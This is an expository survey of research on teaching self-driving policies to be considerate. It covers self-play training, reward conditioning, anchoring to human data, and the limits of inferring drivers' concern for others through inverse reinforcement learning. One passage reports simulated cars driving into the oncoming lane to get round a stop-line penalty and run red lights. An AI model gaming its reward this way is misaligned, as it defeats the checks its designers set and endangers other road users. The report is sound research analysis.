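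The principle about advantage is the most troubling one to apply to real streets. Yang and colleagues instructed the models to be more assertive as the vehicle and more cautious as the pedestrian, because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision. This would mean that the person who would get hurt should give way to the car. Pedestrians may well do this, but many traffic codes give them priority at crossings.

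The principle of a predictable outcome is the most likely to hold outside the game. It doesn't depend on the scoring, and it fits what Zhao and colleagues saw at a real intersection in Shanghai, where some turning drivers accelerated firmly, which seemed to signal that they would not stop. A car could follow this principle by committing early and visibly to going or waiting.

### Doing what the other drivers do

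Landolfi and Dragan tried a simpler way to follow conventions, which is to copy nearby drivers. In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018), they add a penalty to the car's objective for departing from the average movement of the cars around it. They divide the penalty by the variance, which measures how much those cars differ from one another, so the car conforms more when they move alike. If three cars travel at 29, 30 and 31 metres per second, the variance is 1. If they travel at 20, 30 and 40, it is 100, so the penalty for the same departure is a hundredth as large and the car largely ignores them.

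In simulation, the car swerved around a stalled vehicle that it couldn't detect, because every car ahead had swerved there. It moved over for an ambulance without having been given the rule. It also drove above the speed limit because everyone else did, and it followed three cars off the highway at an exit that wasn't on its route. In the speeding case, a convention conflicts with a written rule, and the penalty doesn't determine which should take priority. A designer could settle that with a rulebook that ranks the speed limit above or below keeping up with traffic. Landolfi and Dragan regard the method as temporary because it relies on competent human drivers nearby.

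Landolfi and Dragan showed people videos of the car with and without the penalty in two small studies of about 12 participants each. In the first study, participants rated the conforming car as safer and less frustrating, and they were more willing to share the road with it. Many mentioned that the other car had crashed into the stalled vehicle. The second study left out that scene, so neither car crashed, but 83 per cent still preferred to ride in the conforming car and 91 per cent preferred to share the road with it. The participants only watched videos, and most of the scenes showed the conforming car at its best, so the preference may be weaker in real traffic. One participant chose to share the road with the conforming car but to ride in the other one. Landolfi and Dragan suggest that people may like others to follow the rules but find it attractive to break the rules themselves.

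## The view that skilled driving should come first and manners be adjusted afterwards

Some researchers first teach a policy to drive in simulation, then adjust how it behaves towards others. They train it by *self-play*, in which it interacts with copies of itself, and reward it mainly for reaching its destination without crashing. Training can therefore begin without competent nearby drivers to copy or the recordings needed to estimate how much people care about one another.

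### What copies can teach one another

Self-play has already produced superhuman players of Go, chess and Stratego without any human examples. It appeals for driving partly because simulation now needs little hardware. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single consumer graphics card can simulate between 300,000 and 20 million steps per second. If ten steps represent one second of driving, even the lower figure gives more than eight hours of driving experience for each second of computation.

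The experience is also more varied than recorded driving. The copies start out driving almost at random and improve slowly, so training exposes the policy to many near-crashes that ordinary drivers seldom have. The policy is therefore less likely than one trained by behaviour cloning to end up in an unfamiliar situation.

The argument about manners is that a policy trained among copies of itself is treated the way it treats others. If it cuts in, other copies will cut in on it, and if it blocks merging cars, it will be the blocked car in half its merges. In the merge from the first section, everyone does better on average if everyone yields, so one might expect training to produce yielding.

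Self-play generally won't teach the policy to yield if each copy has only its own reward. The learning algorithm evaluates an action by the reward that the agent taking it later receives. When the copy in car 2 yields, it loses 2, and the 5 that car 1 saves counts only towards car 1's actions. The policy therefore learns not to yield when it is car 2 and to wait when it is blocked as car 1. Self-play does discourage bad manners that hurt the agent itself, for instance when cutting in causes a crash or when a car that blocks a junction gets stuck there. That covers a good deal of bad driving, but not selfish choices that leave the agent's own reward intact.

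### Nine rewards and 1.6 billion kilometres

The best-known demonstration is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025). It describes a simulator called GIGAFLOW that runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. One neural network controls them all, from pedestrians to trucks. Each agent observes the position, speed and size of nearby road users but doesn't know where they are going. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, that would cost under $8,000.

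The reward has nine terms:

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching waypoints and the destination |
| Collision | Penalises hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, more heavily at high speed |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road |
| Comfort | Penalises harsh acceleration and jerky movement |
| Lane | Rewards driving in the right direction and near the centre of the lane |
| Velocity | Rewards forward progress |
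| Reverse | Penalises reversing |
| Stop line | Penalises crossing the line at a red light |
| Time | Takes off a little at every step, except while the car is stationary |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. Cornelisse and colleagues, one of whom also worked on GIGAFLOW, see it as labour-intensive reward engineering. The collision penalty protects other people only from being hit, and none of the reward's terms covers another driver's delay or discomfort.

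Reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight, so an agent has an incentive to drive through a long red light. The team therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. They also made up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and made up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments, so that the rest would learn to allow for bad drivers.

Some behaviour that looks cooperative did appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After 5 billion steps of training (counting each agent's steps separately), cars had begun to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed to get through. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. But making room was also in each car's own interest, since the alternative was a crash or a jam.

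Without having seen any recorded human driving, the finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. Each of those systems specialised in one benchmark. In Waymax, GIGAFLOW's car had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged five of them to be avoidable and the car's fault. In a separate test, the policy drove among copies of itself and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The team gives the US figure for human drivers as one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. The comparison is unfair because every simulated car was set to put safety first, while human drivers can't choose who else is on the road. The policy also received the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that transferring it to physical cars would take further work before anyone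 could make claims about real roads.

### A dial for driving style

GIGAFLOW does not train its agents on one fixed reward. At the start of each episode, it draws a fresh set of coefficients for each agent:

reward = *c*₁ × goal term + *c*₂ × collision term + *c*₃ × comfort term + …

In *reward conditioning*, the network receives the agent's own coefficients as input along with its observations, so it learns to drive under any set of coefficients in the range. After training, a designer can change the driving style by changing the coefficients, without retraining. For example, a low coefficient for red lights makes the car more willing to run them. During training, most agents drive reasonably, some run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No agent can see another's coefficients, so each has to be ready for all of these behaviors.

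A cautious setting can look like a considerate one. Suppose a crash gives car 2 a loss of 100*c*, where *c* is its collision coefficient, and holding its speed in the merge carries a 4 per cent risk of a crash. Holding then has an expected loss of 4*c* and yielding a loss of 2, so car 2 yields if *c* is above 0.5. But if car 1 reliably waits, holding carries no risk. Car 2 then holds its speed at every value of *c*, because the coefficient controls only how heavily it weighs a crash.

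Designers could add a social preference to self-play. They know every agent's reward exactly in a simulator, whereas Sun and colleagues had to assume the other driver's cost function for their courteous car. Designers could add the other agents' rewards, weighted by *w*, to each agent's own, draw *w* at random for each agent in training, and pick a value afterwards. That would combine skill from self-play with an explicit social preference, although the preference would concern the simulated agents' rewards, which may differ from what real people mind.

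Somebody would still have to pick the value, and the benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's scoring ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. Conditioning lets designers watch several styles before they choose, which is better than guessing a weight and training for ten days to see its effect, but it gives them no reason to prefer one style to another.

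### Traffic rules that appear and rules that don't

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to follow GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the result. Their two networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the better-studied one trained on 57 years of driving. It scored 29 out of 100 on the main CARLA test, against GIGAFLOW's 93. The failures are still informative because the researchers watched the recordings to find out what went wrong.

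Some good habits appeared without a specific reward for them. In 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in all but one, although before left turns it often waited until the last three seconds.

The policy did not learn the rule for priority at junctions. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the line from the cars changed which one yielded in only one encounter. The copies of the policy evidently had some convention for deciding who went first, and it worked among themselves, but it was not the one in the traffic code, which would lead a person on the main road to expect the side-road car to wait.

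The stop-sign violations are simpler to explain. The reward gave the car no incentive to stop, partly because the map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are far more common in Tartu. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24 per cent it gave way, but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

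The cars lost reward for touching a stop line while the light was red, but the line crossed only the lane that entered the junction. Some cars therefore moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the researchers define running a red light differently. GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights with what seems to have been a similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

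The policy stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39 per cent of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind her in 71 per cent and passed in front of her in 15 per cent. The researchers count both stopping and passing behind her as yielding, which gives 85 per cent, but a pedestrian might not consider a car that passes just behind her to have yielded. In training, the pedestrians had followed fixed paths regardless of the traffic, so the policy had learned to drive among people who never hesitate or step back.

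Sisask and colleagues also tested whether changing the coefficients changed how the cars drove. Cars with a collision coefficient below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, took part in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent if the coefficient had made no difference. The other driver's level of care made little difference, so a careful driver had only a limited ability to avoid collisions with a careless one. The coefficient for leaving the road affected driving only in the lowest quarter of its range, up to 0.25.

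### Driving among strangers

A policy trained only with copies of itself may have learned to rely on how they behave. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested for this on a benchmark of 1,000 difficult scenarios in which they could change what controlled the other cars. They trained planners by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, about a tenth of GIGAFLOW's total. The planner with the simplest reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard set of rules for following the car ahead, it caused about ten times as many, and further training brought no steady improvement. The gap was even larger for a planner with a more detailed reward.

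The benchmark also gives each planner an overall score out of 100, combining safety, reaching the goal, comfort and keeping to the lane. The table compares the self-play planner with PDM, a planner that follows hand-written rules and learns nothing from other traffic.

| Other traffic | Self-play planner | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play planner's own kind | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| Conditioned policy, aggressive | 58.4 | 34.0 |
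| Conditioned policy, normal | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Conditioned policy, cautious | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Recorded human drivers | 38.8 | 20.6 |

The self-play planner's score falls by about a third when the cars around it are recorded human drivers instead of planners of its own kind. This is weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because PDM, which had no training partners to adapt to, loses 29 per cent between the same two rows. Recorded drivers are probably harder for any planner because they can't react and will drive into a car that is in their way. The collision rates are better evidence that self-play planners depend on driving among their own kind.

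Distelzweig and colleagues trained one conditioned policy and tested it among IDM cars with three sets of coefficients chosen by hand. The aggressive version crashed most and reached its goal most often. The cautious version crashed slightly more than the normal one, which the researchers attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. Crosato and colleagues' car had a similar problem when it reached an impasse with pedestrians at a middling angle. Making a car more cautious may therefore not make everyone safer.

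These results are weaker evidence against GIGAFLOW than against plain self-play, because GIGAFLOW's agents met partners with many different styles, which Distelzweig and colleagues think helps a policy generalise. They object that GIGAFLOW takes an enormous amount of training and that its designers must choose a range of rewards to draw from instead of a single reward. They propose a hybrid that follows PDM when at least one of PDM's options is acceptable and uses the self-play policy otherwise. The hybrid scored higher than the self-play planner in every kind of traffic except self-play traffic, where the two were level.

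Other recent work extends what self-play drivers can do. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive from camera images. Training it directly by trial and error would have been too slow, so they first trained a small teacher in GIGAFLOW's style, with random coefficients for each agent. A larger network then learned to copy the teacher while driving among copies of itself in a world of plain boxes. Finally, they adapted only the part that interprets images to real camera data. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, their best version averaged 38.5, slightly above the 35.7 scored by the same kind of planner trained on human trajectories. In the most extreme scenarios, however, the human-trained planner scored 32.5 and theirs 21.6. *CounterPlay* (2026) proposes further training for driving policies that have already been through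 self-play.

### Bringing human data back

One fix is to keep self-play but penalise the policy for departing from human behaviour. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried this in 2024 with a human-regularised version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that most of these projects use. Their policies became more human-like and coordinated better with recorded drivers, but their simulator was slow, and five days of training covered only 140 million steps in 200 scenarios.

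The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues is a much larger version. The researchers first train an *anchor*, a policy that imitates human driving by behaviour cloning. They then freeze it and train a new policy by self-play to minimise

PPO loss + λ × KL(anchor, policy)

The first part falls as the policy earns more reward. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

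KL(anchor, policy) = sum over actions of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability the anchor assigns to an action and *q* is the probability the new policy assigns to it. Training averages this over the situations the new policy gets into, including many that no human driver in the data encountered.

In the merge, suppose that people in car 2's position yield 80 per cent of the time. A selfish car 2 loses 2 by yielding, so without the penalty it never yields. If it minimises its expected loss plus λ times the divergence, it behaves as follows:

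| λ | How often car 2 yields |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 76% |

As λ grows, the figure approaches 80 per cent. The method works without anyone having to establish whether people yield out of kindness, fear or habit, but somebody still has to choose λ. The penalty would also pull a car that always yields back towards 80 per cent, so it discourages driving more considerately than people do as well as less.

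The researchers trained each policy on 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data. They then tested each policy on 10,000 new scenarios, alongside copies of itself and alongside recorded traffic.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions, recorded traffic | Off-road, recorded traffic | Safe arrivals, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
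| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to training cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving did worse, with an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 per cent. The remaining collisions were also milder. Only 2 per cent involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour in a policy trained with human data, compared with 23 per cent in the policy without it. However, the policy with human data left the road about twice as often, so 30 minutes of data hardly changed the share of safe arrivals. Its trips also took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8.

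Cornelisse and colleagues report that the policies trained with human data were more considerate. They followed at greater distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. This finding is based on watching videos, and much of the difference may be a result of slower driving. The policy without human data was an easy standard to beat, because it had no reward for comfort and a strong incentive to hurry. A comfort penalty like GIGAFLOW's might have produced some of the same improvement, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

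A computer may have done some of the "human" driving in the demonstrations. All the demonstrations came from the vehicle that the dataset labels the self-driving car, because its recorded path is usually the most accurate.

### A larger model as the anchor

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, use a stronger anchor. Theirs is a large model that has learned from human recordings to predict what every road user in a scene will do next. It sees the whole scene, while the small policy in training sees only its surroundings. The model affects training in two places:

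reward = task reward + α × ln(probability the model gives to the action taken)

objective = PPO objective − β × KL(policy, model)

The policy now comes first in the divergence, and this changes what the penalty discourages. With the anchor first, the policy is penalised heavily if it never does something that people sometimes do. With the policy first, it is penalised for doing things that people rarely do, but it can drop some human habits with little penalty. In the merge, car 2 yields about 35 per cent of the time under either order at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.1, it still yields 4 per cent of the time with the anchor first but practically never with the policy first, so the order matters to a designer who wants to preserve an occasional kindness.

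Chang and colleagues measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings. Plain self-play scored 0.710, their rerun of the 2024 method 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but it ran about a tenth as fast and had higher collision and off-road rates than SPACeR. Nearly all of the gain came from the divergence, and rewarding likely actions without it brought no improvement. The anchor did not have to be very good, since one that scored 0.64 by itself still produced a policy that scored 0.73.

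Realism is an imperfect goal. In one scenario, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and SPACeR's car scored lower on the benchmark for driving straight on, even though it stayed on the road. A simulated car can also score higher by reproducing errors in the recordings, such as collisions that never happened. The measure suits Chang and colleagues' main purpose, which is to populate simulations for testing other driving systems. It is less suitable for judging manners, because a driver who gives way where the recorded driver pushed in would also score lower.

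### From copies to people

Whether good behaviour among copies carries over to people depends on what produced it. Avoiding a crash is in everybody's interest, so a policy that has learned to keep its distance will probably do so around humans too. A convention shared among copies is less likely to carry over. Cornelisse and colleagues point to the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, where self-play agents developed conventions that worked with each other but failed with human partners. The cars in Tartu that ignored the give-way line are a similar example from driving.

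Training a policy with recorded human drivers instead of copies of itself doesn't solve the problem. Cornelisse and colleagues trained one this way, and it caused at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenarios with recorded traffic. When copies of it drove together, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. The policy had never trained with drivers who respond to what it does, as people on a real road do.

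GIGAFLOW exposes its policy to thousands of driving styles, including reckless ones, so that it learns to drive defensively and stay safe without anyone else's cooperation. Such a policy should also cope with human drivers. This is a good argument that the car will be safe, but a weaker one that it will be considerate, because a car that can handle other drivers' rudeness may still be rude itself. Anchoring the policy to human data addresses driving conventions more directly, but it ties the car to the habits of whoever supplied the data.

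These tests don't yet show which approach works better with people. In Waymax, GIGAFLOW's opponents were IDM cars that followed the paths of recorded drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues used recorded traffic, which couldn't react to the car as people might, by slowing down to let it in, taking offence or learning to exploit it. On 200 of their hardest scenarios, the policies with human data caused at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases, partly because recorded cars cut in and left no way to avoid a collision. None of the self-play drivers in these tests faced live people, whereas Yang and colleagues tested their crossing-game networks with 24 live players.

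## Can driving data reveal how much people care about each other?

Cornelisse and colleagues' anchor copies how often people yield, whatever their reasons. Anyone who estimates a social value orientation from the same recordings makes the stronger claim that people yield because they care about another driver's loss, and that the recordings show how much they care. This claim must be at least roughly true for researchers to learn from people how much weight the car should give to others. Researchers who write a courtesy term, rely on conventions or begin with self-play mostly don't need it.

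### Many reward functions for one yield

The problem is as old as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They treat degeneracy, the existence of many such functions, as a key issue even when the analyst knows the whole policy.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If an analyst doubles every reward, or adds 10 to each, the same actions remain best. The ambiguity is harmful when reward functions predict the same action in one merge but imply different motives. Suppose the driver of car 2 is selfish and sees a 3 per cent chance of a crash in which she would lose 100 units. She expects to lose 3 by holding her speed, so she yields and loses 2. An analyst who assigns all the danger to car 1, as the table in the first section did, infers that she gave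 up 2 units to save a stranger 5, and concludes that *w* is at least 0.4.

Recording more merges of the same kind doesn't correct the mistake. Under the maximum entropy model, this selfish driver yields 73 per cent of the time, and so does a driver with no fear of a crash and a *w* of 0.6, because 0.6 × 5 is 3. After a thousand merges the analyst would be very confident that *w* is about 0.6, when its true value is zero.

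The angle also depends on how the analyst scales the two drivers' rewards. If car 1 loses 10 instead of 5 when car 2 holds, car 2 starts to yield at 11.3° instead of 21.8°, so the same yield implies much less generosity. Rescaling doesn't matter when only one person's rewards are involved, but an SVO compares two people's rewards, so doubling only one person's changes the comparison.

Watching car 1 doesn't reveal the scale of its driver's rewards either. If she always takes her best action, the doubling doesn't change what she does. The maximum entropy model does assign her rewards a scale, but only from how consistently she chooses, because in the model larger rewards make choices less random. A driver with steady habits will therefore seem to have more at stake than an erratic one, whether or not a delay bothers her more.

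### Separating what people want from how well they choose

So far, car 2 has chosen sensibly given its losses, but real drivers misjudge speeds, forget to check mirrors and act on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can work out what such a person wants. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes every bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

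They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. The proof is short, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function. Here are four ways to explain a driver who always yields at a ramp:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Counts both drivers' losses | Chooses the best action |
| Anything at all, or nothing | Yields regardless |
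| Gives 1 point for yielding at a ramp | Takes whatever scores most right now |
| Welcomes both drivers' losses | Chooses the worst action by its own standard |

The last driver is malicious but so inept that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Nobody would believe this of a real person, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The second and third explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are about as short as possible. The fourth only reverses the first twice, so it is about as long as the first. A realistic account is probably longer than the second and third, because it has to record how strong each human bias is and when it operates. For example, they mention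 an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The observer needs *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

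Estimates of concern may still have value despite the theorem, since every IRL method, including the maximum entropy model, already makes such an assumption. But an estimated angle depends on both the recordings and the assumption, which the recordings can't fully test. The frightened selfish driver is a much more serious alternative to the considerate one than the easily dismissed malicious driver, because the frightened driver plans perfectly well.

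### What else can look like concern

Fear of a crash is one of several things that can raise or lower an estimated angle, and drivers who face the same danger may differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose two selfish drivers each face a 1 per cent chance of a crash if they don't yield. The first counts a crash as a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 1, and she doesn't yield. The second counts it as a loss of 300, so the expected loss is 3, and she yields. A model that assigns both drivers the same reward function will rate the second as more considerate. Some IRL methods also estimate sensitivity to risk, but in a merge they would have to distinguish it from concern for the other driver, which also makes car 2 brake.

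Beliefs about the other driver can also make a considerate person look selfish. Suppose the driver of car 2 weighs both parties equally but thinks car 1 can easily take the gap behind her. She expects car 1 to lose only 1 if she holds, which is less than the 2 she would lose by yielding, so she holds. If car 1 in fact loses 5, the analyst infers that her weight is below 0.4. In Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk's keyboard experiment, what people expected of the other car seemed to decide who went first, although the car's program never changed.

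Differences in skill have a similar effect. A driver who looks well ahead can open a gap by easing off the accelerator and loses perhaps 1, while a driver who notices the merging car late has to brake hard and loses 4. If both have a weight of 0.5, the skilled driver yields and the other does not. An analyst who assumes that everyone loses 2 by yielding will put the first driver's weight above 0.4 and the second's below it.

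Right of way makes driving data harder to interpret because drivers may obey a rule without caring about the person it protects. In the left turns that Zhao and colleagues studied, the turning drivers who gave way had higher angles than the oncoming drivers, who had priority. The measure does not distinguish obedience from goodwill, so the two groups may have cared about each other equally and differed only in what the law required of them.

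A driver's role can also distort estimates of how much she cares about others. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers had more competitive angles than drivers already in the lane, but they compared different people in the two positions. Suppose one person with a weight of 1 drives in both. In the lane, she accepts a loss of 2 to spare the other driver a loss of 5. On the ramp, she pushes in, because she would lose 5 by waiting and the other driver loses only 2 if she doesn't. An analyst who knew the true losses could see that her values were the same both times. But if the analyst underestimates how much the end of the ramp matters, and thinks she would lose only 1 by waiting, her weight appears to be below 0.5. The finding may therefore mean that people become more competitive on a ramp, or only that the model understates the pressure they are under. A difference between the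 two groups of people would explain it only if competitive people used on-ramps more than everyone else.

### When the cars barely affect each other

An analyst can estimate an angle only if different angles would produce different driving, which Schwarting and colleagues treat as a general condition. For example, if nothing car 2 does can change car 1's reward, the weight on that reward does not affect how car 2 drives.

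In the merge, how much car 2's choice reveals about its driver depends on how much car 1 would lose if car 2 held. If car 1 would lose 5, drivers of car 2 above 21.8° yield and those below it hold, so either choice is informative. If car 1 would lose only 0.2, a driver has to be above 84.3° to yield, so nearly everyone holds and seeing car 2 hold rules out almost nothing. If car 1 would lose 20, everyone above 5.7° yields, so yielding doesn't distinguish mildly considerate drivers from very generous ones.

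An analyst has to drop the moments when cars barely affect each other, which makes it harder to tell concern for others from self-protection in the data that remain. Cars affect each other most when they are close together and one of them must soon give way, which is also when a selfish driver has the most reason to worry about a crash.

### How wrong can a model of people be?

Every model of drivers leaves something out, so it matters how quickly small mistakes in the model become large mistakes about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this mathematically and experimentally in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how people act and how the model predicts they will act, and error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true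 ones.

Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, as braking does, a model of human behaviour can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong reward. For any set of recordings, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest squared distance possible between any two candidate rewards.

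The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the recordings. For example, selfish drivers might strongly favour braking at exactly the rates the analyst recorded, to many decimal places. The favoured ranges are so narrow that the analyst's model would still be almost right about selfish drivers overall. Yet the recordings would now be strong evidence of selfishness, and the analyst would interpret them differently because the model doesn't include this quirk. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the data exactly.

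Their second result gives more hope:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model

The average covers the situations the person actually gets into. The number *c* measures how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward parameters. The result requires *c* to be above zero, which roughly means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give the example that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better. They also describe a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

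In the merge, *c* depends on how much car 1 stands to lose. For weights between 0 and 1, the maximum entropy model gives a value for 2/*c* of about 1.8 if car 1 stands to lose 5, and about 76 if it stands to lose 0.5. The same small flaw in the model can therefore distort the inferred weight far more when the cars hardly affect each other. The guarantee is also of little use when the flaw is large. A model that omits the fear of a crash predicts that a selfish car 2 yields in 12 per cent of merges. It actually yields in 73 per cent, so the inferred weight is 0.6 instead of 0.

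Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grid worlds, where a simulated person heads for a distant goal or stops at a nearer place with a smaller reward. This person either underestimated how often moves go astray or cared too little about later rewards. They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and inferred the pad's position. Their simulated players misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, the inferred reward was close to the true one when the model of the player was close to the actual player.

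The researchers also collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes near-perfect play will conclude that they were aiming for a pad closer to where they crashed. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers blended the assumed near-perfect player with a network that imitated the real players.

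This is good evidence that better models of people are worth having, but weaker evidence about concern for others. The researchers estimated a single number, pooled all 10 players into one, and assumed that only one reward fits the data. That assumption fails in the merge, where concern and fear both fit. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee when its conditions fail may get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

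The usual model of people may also impair inferences about their values more than their irrationality does. In tests that included a simulated car, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared an observer who knew how a person was irrational with one who always assumed the standard noisy rationality. The wrong assumption impaired the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person sees only the nearer of two rewards and goes to it, and the second observer wrongly concludes that it must be nearly as good as the other. Similarly, a driver who never looks as far as the end of the ramp could seem not to mind that car 1 is about to run out of road.

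### Recordings of many different drivers

Traffic recordings also mix drivers with different values. Suppose half of the drivers in car 2's position are selfish and half weigh both parties equally. The selfish ones yield in 12 per cent of merges and the rest in 95 per cent, so an observer sees drivers yield in about 54 per cent. The single weight that best fits this rate is 0.43, which is neither group's actual weight nor the average of the two.

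*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines this problem in simulation. Some earlier methods sort demonstrations into groups and learn a reward function for each, which leaves the designer with several reward functions and no rule for choosing one. Koev instead lets the designer choose an angle before training and uses the demonstrations mainly to learn how to drive.

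The starting point is IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns the long-run value of each action from demonstrations and calculates the reward from those values. Koev adds a penalty, so that training minimises

IQ-Learn loss + average of (recovered reward − λ × target score)²

target score = cos(α) × own reward + sin(α) × social impact

The car's own reward covers progress, speed, collisions and arrival. Its social impact is positive when it slows down near a junction while others are approaching, negative when it forces others to lose speed, and zero when it is too far away to affect anyone. The designer sets the angle α and the strength λ. Training then favours a reward function close to the target score from among the many that explain the demonstrations.

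Koev first tried the usual SVO formula, in which the second term is the other drivers' own reward, but it did not distinguish some of the drivers. The demonstrations came from three simulated drivers, which Koev calls experts, trained at 0°, 45° and 90°. The other drivers averaged a reward of 12.16 per episode around the 45° driver and 12.24 around the 90° driver, a negligible difference. Other cars do well whenever a car stays out of their way, for whatever reason. The social impact measure put the three drivers in the right order, at −2.00, 0.68 and 1.76, but scores varied much more between single episodes than between drivers. On Koev's scale, the difference between the 45° and 90° drivers was still negligible.

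The training data contained equal shares of the three drivers. In a grid world with a junction, plain IQ-Learn produced a car that stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when no traffic was coming, although a third of its demonstrations came from egoistic drivers. With the penalty and a target of 0°, the car rushed through. With a target of 45°, it stopped for close traffic and sometimes went ahead of traffic further away. With a target of 90°, it never crossed, like the car without a penalty. In separate runs with the 0° target, the penalty had no effect until λ reached about 0.7, and it worked reliably once λ reached 1.

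The more realistic test used a simulated four-way intersection, where episodes lasted up to 20 seconds:

| Driver | Collisions | Arrivals | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Trained with target 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Trained with target 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Trained with target 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |
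| Trained without a target | 18% | 24% | 58% |

The penalty changes how the car drives. The 45° car's collision rate is lower by 2 points, but this gap is no larger than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for Koev's view that the car learned caution from the altruistic demonstrations. The experts also crash on a quarter of their trips, which makes them poor substitutes for human drivers.

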